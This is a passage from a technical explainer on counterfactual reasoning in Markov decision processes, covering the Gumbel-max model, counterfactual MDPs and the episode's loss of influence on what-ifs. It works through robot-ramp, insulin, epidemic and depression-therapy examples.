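S_{t+1} = argmax over s of [ log P(s | S_t, A_t) + G_s ]

Each G_s has a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. A computer can sample it by drawing V uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculating −log(−log V). With Gumbel noise, each state s has the highest value of log P(s | S_t, A_t) + G_s with probability exactly P(s | S_t, A_t). This is known as the Gumbel-max trick, and it comes from research on how consumers choose between products.

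For a what-if, the noise terms stay the same and the log-probabilities change. One possible set of noise terms for the crate works out like this:

| | Bay 1 | Bay 2 | Bay 3 | Bay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Sum after a hard push | −1.29 | **−0.19** | −0.80 | −0.71 |
| Sum after a gentle push | −∞ | −0.19 | −0.99 | **0.21** |

The hard push sends the crate to bay 2, as in the log, and the gentle push sends it to bay 4. These outcomes depend on the noise value for bay 4 when the other noise values are held fixed. If it is below about 0.51, both pushes send the crate to bay 2. Between 0.51 and 1.42, only the gentle push sends it to bay 4. Above 1.42, the hard push would also have sent it to bay 4, which contradicts the log.

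Bay 3 has no such middle range. For the crate to miss bay 3 after the hard push, the noise for bay 3 must be at least 0.18 below the noise for bay 2. For the crate to reach bay 3 after the gentle push, its noise must be above that of bay 2. Both cannot be true. The general proof that the model satisfies stability is the same argument with symbols. If i has the larger sum under the original action and j has the larger sum under the alternative, then

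log p_i + g_i > log p_j + g_j  and  log p′_j + g_j > log p′_i + g_i.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the noise and leaves p′_j / p_j > p′_i / p_i, which is the condition for a permitted switch.

### Drawing noise that fits the log

Oberst and Sontag describe two ways to draw sets of noise terms that fit an observed step.

The simple method is rejection sampling, which draws a noise term for every outcome and keeps the set only if the model then produces the outcome in the log. For the crate in bay 2, one set in four is kept. The method becomes slow when the log contains a rare transition. The smallest transition probability in the sepsis simulation that Lally and colleagues use is about 1 in 10,000, so a step with that probability takes about 10,000 attempts for each usable set.

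Top-down sampling discards no draws. It works because, with Gumbel noise, the size of the largest sum is independent of which outcome has it.

1. Draw the largest sum, M, from a standard Gumbel distribution.
2. Assign M to the outcome in the log, i. Its noise is then M − log p_i.
3. For every other outcome j, draw a sum from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log p_j and cut off at M, so that no other outcome can exceed the observed one.
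4. Subtract log p_j from each of these sums to obtain the noise.

*Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) gives an explicit formula for the second step. The noise inferred for the observed outcome is an ordinary Gumbel draw plus −log p_i. The added term is 1.4 for a crate in bay 2, 2.3 for a slip with a probability of 10% and 9.2 for an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. An outcome that was unlikely in the episode therefore has a large advantage in the what-if trajectory, provided that the alternative action can produce it.

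Both methods end by adding the inferred noise to the new log-probabilities and choosing the outcome with the largest sum. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) estimates the counterfactual probability of a state as the share of noise samples that lead to it. With 1,000 samples, the standard error for the crate is a little over one percentage point.

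### The crate's answer and the ramp's

The probability that the outcome stays the same also has an exact formula. Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, derive the main part of it in two steps:

- Outcome i has the largest sum under both actions if, for every other j, g_i exceeds g_j + log(p_j/p_i) and also g_j + log(p′_j/p′_i). Only the larger of these matters, so the condition is g_i > g_j + log max(p_j/p_i, p′_j/p′_i).
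- This is a single Gumbel-max draw in which i has weight 1 and each j has weight max(p_j/p_i, p′_j/p′_i), so its probability is 1 / (1 + the sum of those weights).

That is the probability, before anything is known, of getting i under both actions. Dividing by p_i, the probability of the observation, gives

P(i again | i occurred) = (1/p_i) / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} max(p_j/p_i, p′_j/p′_i)).

For the crate, 1/p_i is 4. The weights are 1 for bay 1, 1.2 for bay 3 and 2 for bay 4, so the denominator is 5.2. The crate would have ended up in bay 2 again with probability 4/5.2, or 77%. Bays 1 and 3 are impossible, which leaves 23% for bay 4. The interventional prediction for a gentle push is 25% for bay 2, 25% for bay 3 and 50% for bay 4.

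On the ramp, the model gives the same answer as the threshold calculation. The robot drove fast and slipped, so 1/p_i is 10. The only other outcome is not slipping, which has a weight of max(0.90/0.10, 0.98/0.02) = 49. The probability that a slow robot would also have slipped is therefore 10/50, or 20%. The two answers must match because any stable model is monotone when there are two outcomes, and monotonicity and the slip rates together determine the answer.

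The 20% depends on treating the climb as having two outcomes. If the state also records the time of arrival, a fast climb without a slip and a slow climb without a slip never end in the same state. The slip rates are unchanged, but the weights now add up to 9 + 49 = 58, and the chance of a slip at low speed falls to 10/59, or 17%. That is still within the range of 0% to 20% that the slip rates alone allow, but the answer has changed because of how finely the state is described, which the engineer may have chosen for other reasons.

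### Is there a reason to prefer this model?

Lorberbom and colleagues prove that the Gumbel-max model, though stable, can keep the observed outcome less often than the probabilities permit. Over all the bays where a hard push might leave the crate, the model keeps the crate in the same bay 60% of the time, while the highest possible figure is 70%. They also prove that the model's figure is always at least half of the highest possible.

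No other model can reach the maximum for every pair of actions when there are three outcomes. For example, one action might produce outcomes 1 and 2 with equal probability, a second 1 and 3, and a third 2 and 3. To keep the outcome the same as often as possible when the action changes, the same half of the noise values must produce outcome 1 under the first two actions. The other half then produces outcome 2 under the first action and outcome 3 under the second. To match both as often as possible, the third action would have to produce both 2 and 3 from the same noise values, which is impossible.

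When Oberst and Sontag proposed the Gumbel-max model, they knew of no other model that satisfied stability and could represent any set of probabilities, and they left open whether one existed. Kazemi and colleagues point out that using a fixed order of intervals does not guarantee stability. Haugh and Singal have since answered the question by describing all the models that satisfy stability, of which Gumbel-max is only one. Others, including Lally and colleagues, calculate bounds over the possible models instead of choosing one.

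*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows that Gumbel-max is the only possibility under a stronger assumption, that outcomes arise from a Thurstone process. In this model from choice theory, each option has a fixed score plus random noise, and the option with the highest total is chosen. This reasonably describes a person choosing between products, or software that picks the next word of a text, but it is hard to see why a sliding crate would work that way.

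Lorberbom and colleagues treat the choice of model as an engineering problem. They define a large family of models that includes Gumbel-max and train a program to pick the one that best meets a stated goal, such as estimating the difference between two treatments with as little variance as possible. On simulated sepsis patients, the trained models had lower variance than Gumbel-max. They accept that some will call this approach unprincipled, because no experiment can confirm or refute the result. Lower variance means that fewer samples are needed to estimate an average, but it isn't evidence that the what-if for a particular patient is right.

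### From single steps to a counterfactual MDP

In the causal form of an MDP, the noise of each step is independent of the noise of every other step. Kazemi and colleagues use this to split the inference into separate problems, one for each recorded transition from s_t to s_{t+1} under action a_t. The inferred noise then gives a new probability for every state and action at that time, including states the episode never visited:

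P_{τ,t}(s′ | s, a) = P( f(s, a, U_t) = s′ | s_t, a_t, s_{t+1} )

Here τ is the recorded episode. These probabilities form the counterfactual MDP, which has the same states, actions and rewards as the original MDP and starts in the first state of τ. Its transition probabilities differ from one time step to the next because each step of τ provides different evidence.

Suppose the warehouse robot climbed two ramps, the first slowly and the second fast, without slipping on either. A slip on the first ramp would have shifted its load, and a shifted load raises a fast robot's probability of slipping on the second ramp from 0.10 to 0.30. The manager wants to know what would have happened if the robot had driven fast on both.

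| Situation | Slip probability in the MDP | Slip probability in the counterfactual MDP |
|---|---|---|
| First ramp, slow (as recorded) | 2% | 0% |
| First ramp, fast | 10% | 8.2% |
| Second ramp, fast, load in place (as recorded) | 10% | 0% |
| Second ramp, fast, load shifted | 30% | 22.2% |

The last row shows how evidence from the original episode applies to a state the robot was never in. The robot did not slip on the second ramp with its load in place, so conditions there were not among the worst 10%. With a shifted load, it would slip in the worst 30% of conditions. Ruling out the worst 10% leaves 0.20 out of 0.90, so the probability of a slip is 22.2%.

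If the robot had driven fast on both ramps, it would have slipped at least once with probability 8.2%. Under the original MDP, this probability is 19%, because the conditions on both ramps are drawn anew, even though the robot has already climbed the second one fast without slipping. If the what-if trajectory repeats the recorded actions, the counterfactual MDP reproduces the recorded episode with certainty. Tsirtsis and colleagues use this construction to search for changes to the actions that would have improved the result.

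Treating the steps separately is correct only if the state contains everything that persists from one step to the next. If a leaking forklift left oil on both ramps and the state does not record oil, a slip on the first ramp is evidence that the second is slippery too, but step-by-step inference does not use that evidence. Buesing and colleagues expect inference from the whole history to do better when neighbouring observations are not enough to identify the noise.

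### What happens when the what-ifs are averaged

On the ramp, the counterfactual predictions for all the fast climbs averaged out to the interventional one. Oberst and Sontag state the same equality for the total reward of an episode, with a proof close to the general one by Buesing and colleagues. Let τ be an episode generated by the original policy, u a set of noise terms inferred from it, and τ_new(u) the trajectory that a new policy produces with that noise. Then

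E_new[R] = E_τ [ E_{u | τ} [ R(τ_new(u)) ] ]

The left side is the expected total reward of the new policy with fresh chance events. The right side is the new policy's counterfactual reward, averaged first over the noise that fits each episode and then over episodes. The two are equal because the noise does not depend on the policy, and because generating an episode and then drawing noise that fits it is equivalent to drawing noise from its original distribution.

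Subtracting the original policy's rewards from the counterfactual rewards in each episode shows how much that episode contributes to the overall difference between the two policies. Oberst and Sontag use this to find the patients whose outcomes a learned treatment policy would supposedly have changed most, so that doctors can check their records.

The averages must cover all the episodes that the original policy generates. Averaging over only the failures gives a different figure, just as the slips on the ramp give 20% rather than 2%. The result also assumes that the episodes came from the model.

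Lally and colleagues use the equality to check their own method. In a small grid world, the new policy earns 333 on average. Given the true transition probabilities, their lower and upper estimates of its counterfactual reward averaged 249 and 387 over 100 recorded paths, a range that contains the correct value. This check can expose a mistake in the mathematics or the code, but a wrong causal model can pass it. For example, with the intervals in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, a gentle push moves crates from bay 1 to bay 2, crates from bay 2 to bay 3, and all the others to bay 4. These shares of 25%, 25% and 50% match the MDP exactly, even though bay 3 is the one bay that crates from bay 2 cannot reach under stability.

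## How the original episode loses its influence on the what-if

In a counterfactual MDP, each recorded step is evidence about every other situation the robot could have been in at that time. For example, the clean climb of the second ramp lowered the chance of a slip with a shifted load from 30% to 22.2%, because a robot can slip whether or not its load has shifted. Kazemi and colleagues point out that as a what-if moves away from the episode, it may reach a step where none of its possible outcomes could have occurred in the episode. The episode then has no influence, and the counterfactual probabilities are the same as the MDP's ordinary ones.

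### A slip and a door

Suppose the robot that drove up the ramp fast and slipped could have turned into a side corridor instead. The corridor ends at a door, which is open 70% of the time. At the step where the recorded robot slipped, the two robots have these possible next states:

| Next state | Ramp, fast (as recorded) | Corridor (what-if) |
|---|---|---|
| Slipped | 0.10 | 0 |
| Top of the ramp | 0.90 | 0 |
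| Door open | 0 | 0.70 |
| Door shut | 0 | 0.30 |

The support of a state and action is the set of next states that have non-zero probability. Here the two supports are disjoint, meaning that they have no state in common. Kazemi and colleagues prove that, in this case, the Gumbel-max model's counterfactual probabilities equal the interventional ones. For the corridor, the proof goes as follows:

1. The slip restricts the noise for the two ramp outcomes. "Slipped" had the larger sum, so its noise must exceed the noise for "top of the ramp" by at least log 9, or about 2.2.
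2. The slip does not restrict the noise for the two door outcomes. On the ramp their log-probabilities were −∞, so neither could have had the largest sum, whatever its noise. The model draws every noise term independently, so the evidence about the ramp outcomes does not carry over to them either.
3. In the corridor, the ramp outcomes have log-probabilities of −∞, so what the slip revealed about their noise has no effect.
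4. That leaves log 0.70 plus fresh noise against log 0.30 plus fresh noise. By the Gumbel-max trick, the first is larger with probability 0.70.

The software has inferred the noise, changed the action and recomputed the outcome, yet it gets the same answer as it would have without inferring the noise. Changing the recorded outcome shows this. If the fast robot had reached the top, the chance of an open door would still be 70%, whereas the chance of a slip in a slow climb would drop from 20% to 0%.

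The manager, watching the recording next to the what-if, can't see that the original episode has lost its influence. Both show the same robot and the same start. The what-if robot then passes through an open door and delivers its load. The what-if has a title such as "this episode with a left turn", but from the corridor onwards its trajectory would suit any other episode just as well.

The 70% is the best available answer if ramps and doors have nothing to do with each other, because a slip is then no evidence about a door. But the door was either open or shut when the robot slipped, and turning into the corridor would not have changed that. A what-if faithful to the episode would keep the door as it was, which is impossible if the log does not record it. The figure could be wrong, however, if ramps and doors are related. If frost makes ramps slippery and also jams doors, the slip should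 lower the chance of an open door, but independent noise terms cannot represent this link unless the state includes the frost. Kazemi and colleagues describe the loss of influence as a problem specific to the Gumbel-max model.

### The insulin examples

Kazemi and colleagues introduce the problem with a patient whose blood sugar rises after a dose of insulin, which is rare. Suppose the probability was 2%. The noise inferred for "sugar rises" is then an ordinary Gumbel draw plus 3.9, and the noise for the other results possible after the dose is lower than usual. If the only two results are a rise and no rise, and a rise normally has a 1% chance under another treatment, the inferred noise raises that chance to 50% in the counterfactual.

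However, the patient's record does not influence every what-if. If blood sugar cannot rise to the recorded level from the what-if patient's condition, the probability of that level stays at zero, no matter how strong the evidence for it. Results that could not have followed the recorded dose keep their ordinary noise, because their absence from the record gives no information about that noise. If every possible result in the what-if is of this kind, the patient's record has no effect on the what-if.

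The second example, also invented, is a patient with type 1 diabetes who adjusts the ratio of mealtime insulin to carbohydrates. A drawing shows the recorded path, a band of what-if paths that it influences, and the best path within the band. Another path has an even better result but runs outside the band, and nothing in that part of it depends on how this patient responded to insulin. A doctor who presented it as how the patient's week would have gone would be showing how such weeks go for patients in general.

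### How a what-if drifts away

Changing one action does not necessarily end the original episode's influence on the what-if. A robot on the ramp can slip or reach the top whether it moves slowly or fast, so both actions have the same support, or set of possible next states. But a different action can lead to a different state, and the next step may take the what-if further from the original episode. For example, on a grid where a robot moves at most one cell per step, if the recorded robot goes left and the what-if robot goes right, they are four cells apart after two steps. Positions more than two cells apart have no next cell in common, so the supports no longer overlap.

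A delay can have the same effect as distance. Suppose the what-if robot waits one step before climbing the ramp slowly. By then, the recorded robot has slipped and is on its way to the repair shop, so the two have no next state in common. The counterfactual MDP infers noise separately for each time step, and the recording provides no evidence about the ramp at this step. The chance of a slip therefore falls from 20% to 2%, even though the oil is still on the ramp.

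The original episode's influence also depends on which variables the state includes. In the epidemic model that Kazemi and colleagues use, a state consists of the number of people who can still catch the disease, the number infected and the number of vaccines left. In the recorded run, the agent vaccinates nobody and always has 20 vaccines. Once a what-if agent uses one, it has 19 and cannot get it back. From then on, none of its possible next states could have occurred at the same step of the recorded run, even if the numbers of infected people are identical. The paper does not mention this consequence, but it follows from the model's transition rules. A single vaccination therefore ends the step-by-step influence permanently, even though the number of vaccines left does not affect who infects whom.

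In other environments, the influence can return. If the corridor leads back to the main aisle and the what-if robot gets there at the same step as the recorded one, the episode's chance events apply to it again. Some steps of a what-if can depend on the episode while others do not, and both kinds look the same to the viewer. Longer episodes leave more room for stretches without influence. A what-if that leaves a 20-step episode after step 3 and never rejoins it has 17 steps of ordinary simulation.

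### Better endings from average luck

A search for better actions can favour these stretches. Suppose that, as before, the penalty is 100 for a slip and 10 for a slow climb, and that the penalty for taking the corridor is 10 if the door is open and 50 if it is shut.

| Option | Average cost with fresh chance events | Average cost given the recorded slip |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp, fast | 10 | 100 |
| Ramp, slow | 12 | 30 |
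| Corridor | 22 | 22 |

Before the robot sets off, the corridor is the worst of the three options. After the slip it is the best, although its expected reward has not changed, because the slip is evidence of a bad ramp and makes both ways of climbing it look worse. More generally, a failed episode is evidence of bad luck, but only in states near that episode. A program that maximises reward can avoid the bad luck by choosing states further away, whereas a lucky episode gives it a reason to stay close.

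If the door is unrelated to the ramp, the corridor would have been the better choice on average in these conditions. But the 22 applies to the corridor in general, whereas the 30 is specific to this ramp on this occasion. The difference matters most when the explanation shows only one trajectory. Three in ten corridor runs cost 50, but the most probable one has an open door and costs 10, so showing it alone makes it seem that the robot could have saved 90. The corridor's advantage here is also not a reason to change the policy, since with fresh chance events the corridor costs 12 more on average than driving fast.

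The earlier comparison of a recorded climb with a fresh one had a similar fault, but that method did not infer any chance events. This method does infer them, so checking that a program performs abduction is not enough to show that its what-ifs depend on the episode.

### Blame and avoidable harm

Claims about blame are especially vulnerable to this problem. The "but for" test, which Oberst and Sontag illustrate with medical malpractice, is about one patient rather than patients in general. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) explains that the inferred noise distribution carries information about the individual case, while the prior noise distribution describes the population. When the original episode has no influence on the what-if, the noise is drawn from the prior, and the what-if can support only a claim about the population.

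Suppose a warehouse operator sends robots up the ramp, and some of them slip and deliver late. Had one of these robots gone through the corridor, its delivery would have been on time if the door was open. The Gumbel-max what-if gives every late delivery the same 70% chance of having been on time, so it cannot distinguish the avoidable delays from the others. Under a rule of "more likely than not", the operator would be responsible for all the late deliveries, even though about 30% would have been late anyway. If the door were open only 40% of the time, the same rule would make the operator responsible for none.

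Other claims still hold when the original episode loses its influence on the what-if. A robot in the corridor could not have slipped on the ramp, whatever the noise, so the operator's choice was necessary for the slip. What would have happened instead is uncertain.

Formal accounts of causation also require information about the particular case. Lally and colleagues (2026) note that identifying an actual cause, an action without which the outcome would not have occurred, requires both the causal model and the episode's noise values. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) shows how to use the Gumbel-max model in a framework for dividing responsibility among several agents. The disjoint-support argument applies there too. If a different joint action leads to states that the recorded one could not have produced,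 an agent's share of the responsibility may partly reflect what usually happens rather than what happened in this episode.

### One-step influence and its weaknesses

Kazemi and colleagues turn their result into a test. An episode has one-step influence on a what-if state s′_t and action a′_t if and only if the supports of

P(· | s_t, a_t)  and  P(· | s′_t, a′_t)

have at least one state in common, where s_t and a_t are the recorded state and action at the same time step. A looser version, k-step influence, requires an overlap only once within k steps. The test needs nothing but the MDP's transition probabilities, which they assume are known. They prefer it to comparing the counterfactual and interventional probabilities directly, because they estimate the counterfactual ones by sampling, and sampling error would make it impossible to establish that the two are exactly equal.

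However, the introduction of the same paper defines influence as a difference between the two sets of probabilities, which is not equivalent to the test. The proposition shows that the probabilities are equal when the supports are disjoint, but they can also be equal when the supports overlap, in at least two kinds of cases.

An episode can pass the test but have no influence on the what-if if the what-if step has only one possible result. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) give an example with three states in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, although they use it to make a different point. The recorded step goes from state 0 to state 1, but could also have led to state 0 or state 2. A what-if agent in state 2 always stays there. Both steps can lead to state 2, so their supports overlap and the episode passes the test, but the probability of staying is 100% with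 or without the evidence.

The other exception occurs when the recorded step had only one possible outcome. Suppose the robot drove down an empty aisle and reached the end, as it always does. Every set of noise values fits this observation, so it provides no evidence about the noise. If another action reaches the end 60% of the time, its counterfactual probability of doing so is also 60%, even though the two actions' supports overlap.

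The test also gives only a yes or a no, so the smallest overlap counts in full. To see how little this can mean, suppose the robot has a 0.1% chance of shutting down at any step, and the state "shut down" does not include its location. The ramp and the corridor now have one possible next state in common, so the episode passes the test. The Gumbel-max model gives these probabilities for the corridor:

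| What happened on the ramp | Door open | Door shut | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not used (interventional) | 69.93% | 29.97% | 0.10% |
| The robot slipped | 69.96% | 29.98% | 0.05% |
| The robot shut down | 34.98% | 14.99% | 50.02% |

After a slip, the what-if is practically interventional, whereas after a shutdown it depends heavily on the episode. The supports are the same in both cases, so no measure based on them alone, including the size of their overlap, could distinguish the two. Many cases fall in between, such as the three-state example, where an agent in state 1 moves to state 0 with probability 40% and to state 2 with probability 60%, and the evidence changes these to 35% and 65%.

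A graded measure would show how far the counterfactual probabilities are from the interventional ones. Sampling error is less of a problem for such a measure than for a test of exact equality. With 1,000 samples, the standard error for the open door is about 1.4 percentage points, so the effect of the shutdown would be easy to detect. The slip's effect of 0.03 points would be far too small to detect, but an effect that small would not matter to the manager.

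Smoothing, a common way of estimating probabilities from limited data, can make the support test uninformative. Tsirtsis and colleagues built an MDP from the therapy sessions of 73 patients with depression, using five levels of severity as states. Before adding the data, they gave every transition some weight: 1 for staying at the same level or moving to an adjacent one, and 0.01 for larger jumps. Every transition therefore has a non-zero probability, and all supports are identical. Their paper came out before the influence test, but applying the test to this model would show influence at every step of every what-if.

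Judging by the weights alone, the original episode can have very little influence on the what-if. Suppose the original patient was at the highest severity level and stayed there, while the what-if patient is at the lowest. Without smoothing, the original patient could only have stayed or moved down one level, and the what-if patient could only stay or move up one, so they would have no possible next level in common. With smoothing, the Gumbel-max model raises the probability of each of the what-if patient's two likely next levels only from 49.3% to 49.4%.

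A modeller can avoid this by smoothing only transitions known to be possible. The 2026 paper by Lally and colleagues does this, with a minimum probability of 0.01 in most environments and 0.0001 in the sepsis model. Impossible transitions keep a probability of zero, so smoothing does not make disjoint supports overlap.

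## Searching for better actions while staying tied to the episode

The usual way to keep a what-if trajectory close to its episode is to limit how many actions it may change. Tsirtsis and colleagues use an exact search to find the set of at most m changes to the recorded actions that gives the highest expected reward in the counterfactual MDP. A doctor whose patient did not improve could use the result to see which few decisions would have been most worth changing.

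### The best m changes

The search is for a policy rather than a fixed list of actions. What-if outcomes are still random after the noise has been inferred, so the best second change may depend on how the first one turns out. To enforce the limit of m changed actions, Tsirtsis and colleagues add a counter of changed actions to the state. Once the counter reaches m, the policy has to repeat the recorded actions, whatever happens.

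The program works backwards from the end of the episode. Let T be the number of steps and h(s, r, c) the highest expected reward over the last r steps, starting in state s with c changes left. The agent can repeat the recorded action a_{T−r} and keep all c changes, or take another action and have c − 1 left:

h(s, r, c) = max { R(s, a_{T−r}) + Σ_{s′} P_{τ,T−r}(s′ | s, a_{T−r}) h(s′, r−1, c),
  max over a ≠ a_{T−r} of [ R(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P_{τ,T−r}(s′ | s, a) h(s′, r−1, c−1) ] }

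Here R is the reward and P_{τ,T−r} the counterfactual transition probability. With c = 0 only the first line applies, and with r = 0 the value is zero. The best expected reward for the whole episode is h(s_0, T, m), and the program recovers the policy by recording which option had the highest value in each state.

For example, suppose the warehouse robot drove fast up two ramps and slipped on both. A slip costs 100 and a slow climb costs 10, as before. The first slip shifted the load, which raises the probability of a slip on the second ramp to 0.30 at high speed and, let us say, 0.06 at low speed. The second slip shows that conditions on that ramp were among the worst 30%, which gives these expected costs for the second ramp:

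| Load at the second ramp | Fast (as recorded) | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 100 | 30 |
| In place | 33 | 17 |

The program then moves back to the first ramp, where a slow robot would have slipped with probability 20%. If it may change only one action, changing the one on the second ramp gives a total cost of 100 + 30 = 130. Changing the one on the first ramp gives an expected cost of 10 + 0.2 × (100 + 100) + 0.8 × 33, or about 77, so the program chooses the first ramp. With two changes, the expected cost falls to 49, compared with 200 in the recording.

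The search's computation is proportional to n² × |A| × T × m, where n is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, T the number of steps and m the number of permitted changes. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the search on artificial problems with 20 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, which comes to 80,000 operations for each permitted change. Such a problem has 10^20 possible sequences of actions. Estimating the counterfactual probabilities took an average of 62 seconds per episode.

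The search can always repeat the recorded actions, so its result is never worse than the recorded outcome. An improvement is therefore not evidence that anyone made a bad decision. In the artificial problems, the agent took the best action 95% of the time, and the search still found improvements. These improvements were larger, relative to the recorded outcome, in more random environments, probably because there was more bad luck to correct in hindsight. The number of different explanations also grew quickly with m in these environments, and Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest keeping m low so that people can look through them.

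### Seventy-three patients in therapy

Tsirtsis and colleagues also applied the search to data from a clinical trial of treatments for mild to moderate depression. They used the records of 77 patients who had received cognitive behavioural therapy, leaving out four who had attended fewer than ten sessions. The other 73 attended up to 20 weekly sessions. The state was one of five levels of severity, based on a questionnaire the patient filled in at each session, and the action was the theme the therapist chose for the session, from a set of 11. The reward ranged from 1 at the most severe level to 5 at the least severe.

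With up to three changes of theme, most patients would have done only slightly better. The expected improvement was above 3% for a fifth of patients. A patient who stayed at the middle level for 20 sessions would have a total reward of 60, so a 3% improvement amounts to about two sessions at one level better. Allowing more changes did not help much. Tsirtsis and colleagues take this to suggest that most therapists' choices were almost optimal in retrospect.

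The result has another possible explanation. The 73 patients provide at most 1,387 transitions for 55 combinations of severity and theme, an average of about 25 each. If the estimated probabilities hardly differ between themes, changing the theme can't make much difference in the model, even if it would have helped the patient. The search also couldn't recommend a theme that no therapist had tried at that level of severity, because Tsirtsis and colleagues gave such combinations a reward of minus infinity.

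For one patient, the expected improvement was 9.5%. The search most often changed sessions 10, 13 and 16, counting from zero. Session 10 came when the patient had begun to get worse after a partial recovery. The search repeatedly replaced restructuring thoughts with behavioural activation, which encourages patients to resume activities. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the trial found this sensible, since restructuring is very hard for patients with severe symptoms. In the best of 1,000 courses drawn from the counterfactual MDP, the patient avoided most of the decline, but because this was the best draw, the result partly reflects luck as well as the change of themes.

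The psychologist's opinion supports the recommendation as general clinical advice, but it can't confirm that this patient would have improved. That conclusion depends on the choice of the Gumbel-max model, as Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge.

### Continuous states, continuous actions and whole policies

Later methods extend the search to other settings, but not all of them keep the episode's chance events.

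In *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023) keep the noise values from the recorded episode. They study states made up of real numbers, such as a patient's vital signs in intensive care, and assume that only one noise value could have produced each recorded transition. Suppose the model predicts a blood pressure of 80 before noise is added. If the recorded value is 74, the noise was −6. If the model predicts 90 under another treatment, the same noise gives a counterfactual value of 84, with certainty.

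Because nothing random is left, the search only has to find a list of actions. It can no longer fill in a table of states, since the states are real numbers and almost every list leads to different ones. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. They search with A*, which sets aside options whose best possible result is too low. A* finds the best list if similar states lead to similar next states and rewards, but in the worst case it takes as long as trying every list.

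In a model that adds noise in this way, the episode always influences the what-if trajectory, because the −6 applies in every state the what-if patient could reach. But this follows from the model's assumption, which may be wrong for a patient in a very different condition. Data also do not always determine the counterfactual predictions of such models. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez avoid this problem in their experiments by giving each component of the state its own noise variable.

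Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, look for small adjustments to continuous actions, such as doses of insulin. They measure the distance between two lists of actions by adding up the relative changes:

D = Σ_t |a_t − a′_t| / (|a_t| + δ)

where δ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. The aim is to find a trajectory with a higher total reward than the recorded one and the smallest possible D. They use no causal model, and the simulator draws every next state afresh.

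As a result, better luck can be mistaken for a better action. Suppose the robot drove up the ramp at 2.00 metres per second and slipped. A new run at 1.99 metres per second has a distance of only 0.005 and will avoid the slip about nine times out of ten. It meets the definition of a counterfactual trajectory, although the change in speed had almost no effect on the result.

The evaluation has the same weakness. Dong and colleagues generate ten trajectories for each test episode and count a success if at least one gets more reward than the original. In a simulated Moon landing, their method succeeded for 81% of episodes, while rerunning the existing policy succeeded for 61%. Some of that 61% may come from switching off the random exploration in the policy's actions, but the comparison shows that a trajectory can get more reward without containing a better decision.

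Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes*, change a policy instead of an episode, so there are no recorded chance events to keep. In their example, an impatient loan applicant is rejected with probability 0.411, and the goal is to reduce this to 0.2 or less with the smallest change in behaviour. The solution changes only how often the applicant gives up when the bank sends the application back for reworking, from 70% of the time to 14%. This is useful for the next application, but it does not show whether persisting would have secured a loan that the applicant has already lost. Kobialka and colleagues note that their method assumes no causal knowledge and compares policies rather than paths.

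### A few changes can lead far away

The limit m applies to actions, but influence depends on states. The robot that turns into the corridor may change only that one action and repeat every later action in the recording, but "drive forward" now takes it towards a door instead of up a ramp. In the epidemic model, a single vaccination is enough to end the step-by-step influence permanently. A search with m = 1 can therefore return a what-if in which everything after the change is an ordinary simulation.

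Conversely, a what-if can change many actions and still stay close to the episode. Suppose the recorded robot drove fast up 20 ramps without slipping, and the manager asks what would have happened if it had driven slowly every time. All 20 actions change, but the slow robot would not have slipped either. It would have reached the same places at the same steps, so the episode provides evidence at every ramp. The distance used by Dong and colleagues has the same limitation as m because it also compares only actions.

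### Influence within k steps

Kazemi and colleagues add a limit on the states. Requiring one-step influence at every step would rule out most alternatives, so they use the weaker k-step version.

At step t, the episode has k-step influence on a what-if state and action if at least one path of k steps from there includes a state with one-step influence. If t + k ≥ T, the recording is too short to decide, and the definition treats the condition as met. A larger k weakens the constraint. The supports must overlap immediately when k = 1, and k = T + 1 in the experiments means no constraint. The search looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that change at most m actions and never lead to a state without k-step influence.

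The algorithm removes the forbidden parts of the counterfactual MDP before the search begins:

1. For each recorded step, collect all the next states that the recorded state and action could have produced.
2. Search backwards from these states through the original MDP for up to k steps, and keep every state found.
3. Keep the transitions between these states, together with all transitions from step T − k + 1 onwards, where the algorithm no longer applies the condition.
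4. Delete unreachable states, dead ends and any action that has some probability of leading outside the kept set.
5. Run the recursion for m changes on what is left.

Kazemi and colleagues describe step 2 with a single set of states from all time steps, but their definition of influence compares the what-if with the recording at the same time step. An implementation has to keep a separate set for each time step, because a state the recorded robot could have reached at time step 3 provides no evidence about a what-if robot at time step 8.

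As an example of the deletion in step 4, suppose the recorded robot recovers from its slip and continues along the main aisle, and the corridor leads back to this aisle. The what-if robot can rejoin the recorded route in two steps if the door is open, but needs a five-step detour if it is shut. With k = 2, the kept set includes the robot at the open door but not the robot at the shut door. The door is shut 30% of the time, so the algorithm deletes the turn into the corridor. If k is 5 or more, the algorithm allows the turn.

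The condition deletes an action that has even a 0.1% chance of leaving the set, but keeps a state that has only a 0.1% chance of rejoining the recorded route. It also requires only that a path back exists, not that the agent takes it. For example, a robot that drives up and down a parallel aisle, always two steps from the main one, has k-step influence for k = 3 at every step, even if it never returns. The value of k therefore does not limit how long a what-if can continue without being influenced by the episode.

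### Three experiments

Kazemi and colleagues tested the algorithm on recordings made with deliberately poor policies. The pruned models were often much smaller than the full ones, which makes the search faster:

| States left in the counterfactual MDP | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 6 | k = 7 | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 12 | 15 | 15 | 147 | 192 |
| Epidemic | 8 | 43 | 157 | 210 | 19,355 |
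| Sepsis, patient dies | 11 | 14 | 3,477 | 4,055 | 6,996 |

In these figures, the same state at two different times counts as two states. At k = 1, the strictest condition, only the recorded episode is left in all three cases, so there are no what-if trajectories.

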